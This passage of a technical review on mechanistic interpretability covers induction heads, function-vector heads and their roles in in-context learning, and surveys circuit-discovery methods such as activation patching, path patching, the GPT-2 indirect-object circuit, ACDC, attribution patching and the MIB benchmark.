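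Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all of $\Delta$ disappeared without the induction heads. Removing a head of another kind usually raised it, apparently because context can make up for knowledge the model has lost. For full-scale models, the original evidence was mainly correlational. The researchers did no ablations on these models, because the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than the size of the model, and they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each training run, compared with 200 for each small model.

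A more recent test on small open models found a weaker effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the single best induction head from each of eight models and measured how well the model could still complete copied sequences. Removing the head clearly hurt OPT-125m and two Pythia models, but had little or no clear effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. The task was copying, which should have favoured induction heads.

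Ablation also has a limitation that applies at any scale. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, removing a head from a finished model shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that point in training, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. Showing that requires intervening in training.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested how changing the training data affects the formation of induction heads. They used influence functions to estimate how much each training sample pushes the behaviour of an induction head up or down. They then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads emerge. When they left out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Adding or removing the same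 number of random samples had almost no effect.

The influential samples were highly repetitive: LaTeX, XML, lists of coordinates, and strings of repeated gibberish. The token-loss difference rose when the heads formed early and fell when they formed late. Chen and colleagues regard this as direct causal evidence, though they allow that hidden confounders may remain. For example, a model could learn something else from repetitive text that also helps it predict later tokens. The models' induction scores ended up at similar levels regardless of the data they received, so the samples mostly affected when the heads formed.

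### Why the heads appear suddenly

Chen and colleagues found evidence that the transition isn't sudden simply because the model met the right kind of text at that moment. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, and samples from well before or after the transition also worked when the researchers inserted them into the transition window. Induction scores still rose when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the samples in that window. The explanation has to come from how the parts of the circuit depend on one another during learning.

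Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how induction heads form in a simplified case. Their model receives $N$ item-label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers, and all its weights start at zero. Items, labels and positions are random vectors, so the model can't memorise anything about them.

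With vectors of dimension $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace, however large $D$ is. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors together doesn't change the data distribution, so it doesn't change the average gradient either. The same holds for labels and positions. Only a few simple kinds of matrix are unchanged by all these rotations, and 19 numbers are enough to describe them.

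Three of the 19 numbers grow large in training, and together they make up an induction circuit:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $\beta$ makes the repeated item attend to the label whose tag matches.
- $\gamma$ sends the retrieved label to the output.

When the researchers allowed only these three numbers to change, training looked much the same and was even slightly faster.

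The numbers grow in a fixed order, starting from the output. An untrained attention layer returns the average of everything in the context. This average contains the right label, diluted by all the others, so passing it to the output is a little better than predicting nothing. The pressure to do so is proportional to $1/N$, and $\gamma$ grows first. The second layer can then start to learn where to attend, but it needs tags, and at this stage the first layer supplies only a faint trace of each item at the position of its label. Dilution now enters twice, so the pressure on $\beta$ is proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, any improvement in the tags pays off immediately, and $\alpha$ grows fast. If $T$ is the time at which each number passes one half, then

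$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the time grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the wait for a working circuit. Most of that wait goes into learning to read a tag that the model barely writes yet, and the last step is quick. This accounts for a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

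The timing result needs stronger assumptions than the 19-dimensional one: only the three numbers can change, all the vectors are exactly perpendicular, and the right answer is always the last pair. It describes how the parts of a circuit can delay one another, but the exact power of $N$ should not be applied to language models.

Abrupt formation doesn't depend on language either. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed a task in which the context is a series of independent random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$. The final vector, the query, is correlated with only one of them, at a hidden position $t_0$. The target is a transformed and slightly noisy copy of the next vector, $e_{t_0+1}$. The matched vector has no distinguishing mark, so the model has to compare the query with the whole context to find it. The matched vector also has no fixed relation to its successor.

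Transformers trained on this task made no progress for a while, then improved sharply at the same moment that scores for previous-token heads and induction heads rose from chance to nearly 1. Gonon and colleagues saw this in every model that solved the task, across models with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. They also froze the attention layers of one trained model and retrained only its input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, so the circuit was not specific to Gaussian vectors. State-space models and other architectures without attention did much worse on the original task with similar budgets.

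Gonon and colleagues also studied how the match becomes so exact. In a simplified attention model, the weights kept growing while their direction settled on the one that separates the matching position from the others by the widest margin. Larger weights in that direction widen the differences between attention scores, so the head attends more and more to a single position. They proved that this happens when the training loss falls to zero and further technical conditions hold.

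### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for regularities in models trained on ordinary web text. They varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences the model sees before each update of its weights, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens in a sequence. The number of updates before induction heads emerge follows a simple formula:

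$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying both sides by $BC$ converts the number of updates into the number of training tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

By this formula, doubling the context size makes the heads form after about 35% fewer updates but 30% more tokens. The drop in updates seems to contradict the result of Muşat and colleagues that a longer context delays the circuit. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues, in which longer contexts delayed emergence in an artificial recall task. They attribute the conflict to the choice of task. In real text, a longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs to learn from, and these gains outweigh the greater difficulty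 of finding the right match. In an artificial recall task, a longer context mostly just adds difficulty. Muşat and colleagues used the same kind of task, so this explanation may apply to their result too.

The formula probably leaves out some features of a training run. Anthropic's small models were trained on about a million tokens per update, in contexts of 8,192 tokens. For these values, the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before Olsson and colleagues saw the heads appear. The models' learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

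Repetition in the text decides whether the heads form at all. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, they never did. Aoyama and colleagues distinguished two properties of repeated pairs. The frequency $f$ is the share of tokens at which some A returns after an earlier A B. The reliability $r$ is how often B then follows again. They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text, imposed different values of $f$ and $r$, and trained a two-layer model on each version. The line between success and failure lay close to

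$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form, B has to follow about 37% of the time if one token in ten is such a return, and about 89% of the time if only one in a hundred is. Reliability matters more than frequency, which makes sense because a head that copies B is of little use when B seldom comes back. Near the threshold, other properties of the data determined whether heads formed. In one borderline condition, they formed only when a few words were very common, as in natural language, and words also fell into categories.

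Models whose induction heads form earlier don't always perform better. As Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size, the heads formed in fewer updates, but the final loss on new text first fell and then rose.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference to measure how well a model learns in context. The term "in-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and the model does the next one. Researchers measure this ability by accuracy.

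They knew of both meanings and chose the loss because it doesn't depend on a selection of tasks. But the two meanings don't always coincide. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then gives "fast". A literal induction head can't supply the answer, "slow", because the prompt contains no earlier "fast" to match and no "slow" to copy.

Function vectors offer another explanation for this case. The average output of certain attention heads over many antonym prompts carries a compact representation of the task "give the opposite". Adding this average to a model's computation can make the model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no useful examples. Heads that carry such representations are called function-vector heads.

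A test devised by Todd and colleagues in 2024 identifies them. For each task, the researcher first records a head's average output $\bar{h}$ over correct prompts. The next step is to shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and to replace the head's output with $\bar{h}$. The score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = p\big(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\; h := \bar{h}\big) - p\big(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}\big)$$

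Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the rest. The scores were still related. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

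This relation matters for ablation, because removing many top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. The 2024 study *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* found that removing a small share of induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also saw few-shot accuracy fall when they removed the heads with the highest induction scores. They then repeated the experiment but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random ones. Accuracy still fell substantially when they instead removed function-vector heads and kept the top induction heads. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered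 about equally.

The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with at least 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Most of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure.

Sparing the overlapping heads involves a judgement, because a head that scores high on both tests may help by carrying a task representation, by doing induction, or both. The experiment shows that induction heads without a strong function-vector score contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models, but it cannot show which ability makes an overlapping head useful.

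### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed both types of head through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

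Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy fits this idea, since it begins to improve when induction heads appear and continues to rise long afterwards. Alternatively, heads whose induction scores fall might still perform induction alongside other functions, and score lower only because their attention has become more varied. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely, because function-vector heads with low induction scores were also important. However, the stepping-stone idea doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

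### A replication with three ways of building a model

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. They trained the first, which had 36 separate layers, in the usual way. They started the second, a "grown" model, with four layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them during training until it had 36. The third, a "looped" model, ran one block of eight layers twice.

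In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. But removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more on both measures than it hurt the ordinary model.

The grown model's history partly explains this reliance. Its twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the initial four-layer network, and ten of the twelve came from two heads that were already good at induction before the first duplication. Duplication then spread copies of these early heads through the depth of the model.

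Kapl and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose at each position in the text after removing 9% of the heads. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly constant. When they removed induction heads, the increase kept growing along the text. This helps to explain why $\Delta$ is so sensitive to induction heads, since it is the difference in loss between two positions and an equal increase at both cancels out. In the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads still raised the loss on later tokens more than removing induction heads did. Induction heads eventually mattered more only in the grown and looped models. A large effect on $\Delta$ therefore doesn't mean that induction heads are the most important heads for predicting late tokens.

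### Stronger induction without better few-shot learning

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training a model to have more of them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets into the training text, each a sequence of 20 random tokens written twice. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero. The comparison models were trained with the same amount of computation, but only on natural text.

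At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers. Accuracy on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed at any size. On a second set of tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the models performed about equally at the smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text was clearly better. Induction, which the snippets were meant to promote, also peaked earlier and higher in that model than in the models of the same size trained with snippets.

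Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads from each layer and measured the change in accuracy on the second set of tasks. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
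| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that training on natural text produces a few induction heads that the model relies on, while the snippets produce redundant ones. The results only partly support this. When the baseline is the random control instead of the intact model, the drop at 0.5 billion parameters is larger with snippets (14 points) than without (10 points). One control also improved accuracy by 17%, which suggests a good deal of noise. The better-supported finding is that a model can have stronger or earlier induction heads without being better at learning from examples. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and models trained with them predicted ordinary text slightly worse, which may have offset some benefit.

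Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy in these ablations, but this doesn't overturn Yin and Steinhardt's result. Sabry and Belz did not keep heads with high function-vector scores out of the ablations, and their tasks came from the collection Todd and colleagues had used to study function vectors.

### What remains of the original claim

Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads account for nearly all of the improvement at later tokens still holds for small attention-only models. In larger models, induction heads contribute to that improvement, and in those trained in the ordinary way, their effect grows as the text goes on. The broader claim that they are the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models does not hold for few-shot accuracy.

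Few-shot tasks that consist of copying in order are an exception. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, studied models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. They recorded the probability of each of the other words by its lag, or distance from the first occurrence of the repeated word. Averaging over 5,000 shuffles removed the influence of meaning.

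Most of the models favoured lag +1, the word that had followed the repeated one. When Bajaj and colleagues removed the 100 heads with the highest induction scores, this preference shrank or almost vanished. Removing 100 random heads usually strengthened it. The preference was weak. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the word at lag +1 had a probability of about 0.004 with one induction head removed and 0.0002 with 100 removed, while guessing evenly among 500 words would give 0.002. Llama showed hardly any preference even before any heads were removed. The effect may be so small because a single repeated word is little reason to expect the whole list to repeat.

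In a second experiment, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn to do this reliably. In Llama and Qwen, removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads. This task is few-shot learning by the usual definition, and induction heads matter for it because it requires reproducing a sequence.

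Induction heads may also contribute indirectly, if function-vector heads develop from them. Sabry and Belz found that earlier induction in the smaller models did not improve few-shot accuracy, which gives this idea no particular support, but they did not track function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing the idea more directly by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

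## How circuits are located and tested

Induction heads are fairly easy to look for, because researchers know what they do and can score every head for it. Most behaviours offer no such starting point. A researcher may see that a model completes a certain kind of sentence correctly without knowing which components are responsible or what to test them for. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) identified a workflow that studies of such behaviours had in common. Together with the checks that usually follow, it runs like this:

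1. Choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric that measures it. Pair each prompt with a similar one that calls for a different answer.
2. Divide the model into a graph. The nodes might be layers, heads, neurons or learned features, and the edges are the connections between them.
3. Alter the nodes or edges and measure how much the metric changes.
4. Discard the parts that make little difference.
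5. Work out what the remaining parts compute, for example from their attention patterns.
6. Run the circuit without the rest of the model and check that the behaviour survives.

### Activation patching

The third step usually relies on activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the first prompt and stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the second prompt and records the output. The patched run uses the second prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two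 landmarks.

Patching only reveals components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If both prompts are in English and ask for a location, patching won't reveal the components that handle the language or the request for a location. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends choosing the difference deliberately. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the model represents the language, while swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" shows where it determines which fact to look up.

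The metric is often the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The normalised patching score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$s = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the answer. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", might be 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If restoring one head's clean activation in the corrupted run moves the difference from −3.5 to −2.1, the head's score is (−2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.2, so restoring this head alone recovers a fifth of the behaviour. Another head might score −0.1 because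 restoring it lowers the logit difference to −4.2, further from the clean prompt's answer.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by inserting an activation from the corrupted run into a run on the clean prompt. Restoring a component's clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting it tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron brings back the whole behaviour, because its stored activation already reflects both words. Restoring one component at a time therefore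 finds only the neuron, while corrupting one at a time finds both, because the behaviour breaks without either.

Redundant components have the opposite effect. If either of two heads can supply the answer, corrupting only one doesn't change the answer, but when both are corrupted, restoring either one brings it back.

### Patching a single path

In ordinary patching, a change spreads to every later component, so the result can't show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a version with four runs, which measures how one head (the sender) affects a receiver, such as the query of a later head:

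1. Run the original prompt and record all activations.
2. Do the same with an alternative prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the alternative prompt and hold every other head's output at its original value. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, set only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

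The drop in the logit difference in the last run measures how much the connection matters. Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route through them, but the signal can still pass through MLP layers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized the technique into a formalism that covers any set of paths.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, developed path patching to explain one natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, with random names, places and objects. The task is called indirect object identification, because the right answer is the indirect object of the second clause. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and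 the average difference was 3.56. The researchers used the same sentences with three unrelated names as alternative prompts, which keep the grammar but have no single right answer.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that they believed carries out this procedure, and sorted the heads into seven classes. The table lists the classes roughly in the order they act. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

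| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | a tag saying that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
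| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | final "to" | varies | mostly names, when the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output, first patching each head's direct path to the logits. This identified three heads that strongly favoured the right name. These heads, called name movers, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at many names through each head's OV matrix. For every name mover, the name was among the top five promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.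 Negative name movers also attend to names, but lower their logits. The researchers speculated that this limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries, which led them to four heads. When they disrupted these paths, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They named these four S-inhibition heads because they steer attention away from the subject of the sentence.

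The S-inhibition heads write two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, the researchers constructed sentences that kept, scrambled or reversed each signal, and patched the heads' outputs from these sentences into the original run. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name. Reversing the position signal alone made the model prefer "John".

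The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they can read the position of the first "John" only if earlier heads have written it there. Patching the paths into their values identified the duplicate-token heads and induction heads, and patching the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads. The previous-token and induction heads form the familiar induction circuit, but its output here indicates the position of the first "John", whereas an induction head would normally predict that "went" comes next.

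When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, they were surprised to find backup name movers, heads that started to promote "Mary" in their place. The logit difference therefore fell by only 5%. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, had made the model robust to such losses, but they did not test this. Backup heads can hide the importance of the heads they replace. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, how much a head matters depends on which others are present. Backups usually compensate only partly, however. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% for researchers to detect.

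### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average taken over the sentences with three unrelated names. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. They proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform the task about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
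- Completeness: the circuit and the model should still match after losing the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- Minimality: every head should matter. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference, so $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ should be large.

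The faithfulness gap was 0.46, compared with the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head also passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

The completeness results were mixed. The gap stayed small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they picked heads one by one to widen the gap, they found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit must therefore leave out something the model uses.

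Completeness is needed because faithfulness alone is weak evidence, and several circuits can be equally faithful. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one, each is perfectly faithful by itself but describes only half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem in a reduced version of their circuit, which had 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but it did clearly worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads.

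The researchers also used the circuit to predict an error. Since the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, they inserted a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John". They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit.

The explanation covers only attention heads, and the MLP layers stayed intact in all the tests of it. GPT-2 small could still do the task when the researchers removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together.

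### How corruption and metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda showed that patching one head at a time would have missed many of the known heads in the circuit. They corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its embedding, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured the probability of the right answer, replacement revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads. Noise revealed two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head. Neither method revealed more than one of the three name movers, whether they measured probability or logit difference.

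Noise can also push a model into states that never occur on real text. Head 0.10 helps with the task on ordinary sentences, but under noise it appeared to do harm, and it largely stopped attending to the first "John". In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacement did. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement because it keeps the corrupted prompt the same kind of sentence as the original.

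They also prefer the logit difference to probability. With replacement, both negative name movers were found using the logit difference, but only one using probability. The right answer's probability may already be close to zero in the corrupted run, which leaves a harmful head little room to lower it further, whereas the logit difference has no lower limit.

Ablation involves a similar choice about what should replace a head's output. Setting the output to zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on its average value, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Replacing the output with an average removes only the information that varies across the sentences used to compute it. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Ordinary task sentences all repeat one name, so an average over them would have preserved that information, and heads that were supposed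 to be switched off would still have given the circuit part of the answer.

### Automating the search

Doing all this by hand takes a long time. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its input, heads, MLP layers and output, if one counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the algorithm proposed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates the patching experiments. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from the corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. If the shift stays within a chosen tolerance, ACDC permanently removes the edge. In the original tests, it recovered most of several circuits that researchers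 had found by hand.

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. It is also greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision. If two edges carry the same information, it can remove the first without harm and then has to keep the second, so the circuit it returns may depend on the order of the tests.

Attribution patching is much cheaper because it estimates all the effects at once from gradients. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The version for edges, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from $u$ to $v$ the score

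$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial (\text{input to } v)}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ and $m$ is the metric. The gradient shows how the metric responds to a tiny change in what $v$ receives, and multiplying by the full change extrapolates from that.

The extrapolation fails when the metric doesn't change linearly with the activation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the typical case, in which the metric is flat around the clean prompt, so an important edge gets a score near zero. Suppose the metric equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the metric by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

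EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean run, using a separate backward pass for each point. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, three fall on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.3. The estimated effect then has a size of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, close to the true value of 1. This example interpolates the activation itself, while the original EAP-IG interpolates the embeddings of the two prompts.

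Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues published in 2025, needs only one backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of each neuron's response as constants for each prompt. The model's output on that prompt stays the same, but its gradients become more reliable. Where two signals multiply, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. Because the attention weights are fixed, a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, even though S-inhibition heads affect the name movers this way.

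Another approach is to learn a mask. Each component gets a number between 0 and 1 that blends its normal activation with its corrupted one. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the behaviour, with a penalty for each component kept. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes a method of this kind alongside ACDC and EAP-IG, so users can compare a circuit found by one method with one found by another. Learning a mask tests components in combination, but it requires a training run instead of a few passes through the model.

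### Comparing the methods

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare such methods. Its circuit track covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Methods can submit a ranking of a model's nodes or edges. The benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model, and gives everything outside each circuit its activation from a counterfactual prompt. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define faithfulness on this benchmark as a ratio:

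$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. Plotting $f$ against circuit size gives two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit without the negative name movers may favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, which improves CPR and worsens CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding the components that help with a task, and CMD to trying to explain everything the model does.

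The 2025 competition attracted eight circuit methods from three teams. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how to choose edges from them. They dropped edges whose scores switched between positive and negative across resamples of the data, reserved a share of the circuit for edges with strong positive scores, and replaced greedy selection with integer programming. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. These are results for the indirect object task:

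| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | – | 0.72 | – |
| Exact edge patching | – | 2.30 | – | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (interpolating inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Combined scores (hybrid) | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
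| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

On Qwen, EAP-IG beat exact patching, even though EAP-IG only approximates the effects that exact patching measures. This is probably because exact patching tests each edge with the rest of the model intact, and these effects don't simply add up when thousands of edges change together. Results can also carry over poorly from one model to another. In the table, scoring whole paths was among the best methods on GPT-2 small but among the worst on Qwen.

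Arora and colleagues compared RelP with the benchmark's published baselines on Llama-3.1 8B. Averaged over five tasks, RelP had a CMD of 0.08, the same as EAP and slightly better than the 0.10 of EAP-IG. These averages give little reason to prefer RelP to EAP, which also needs just one backward pass, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on the benchmark and it had the best or joint best score on three of the five tasks. The choice between nodes and edges mattered far more, as node-level attribution patching scored 0.45, partly because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges.

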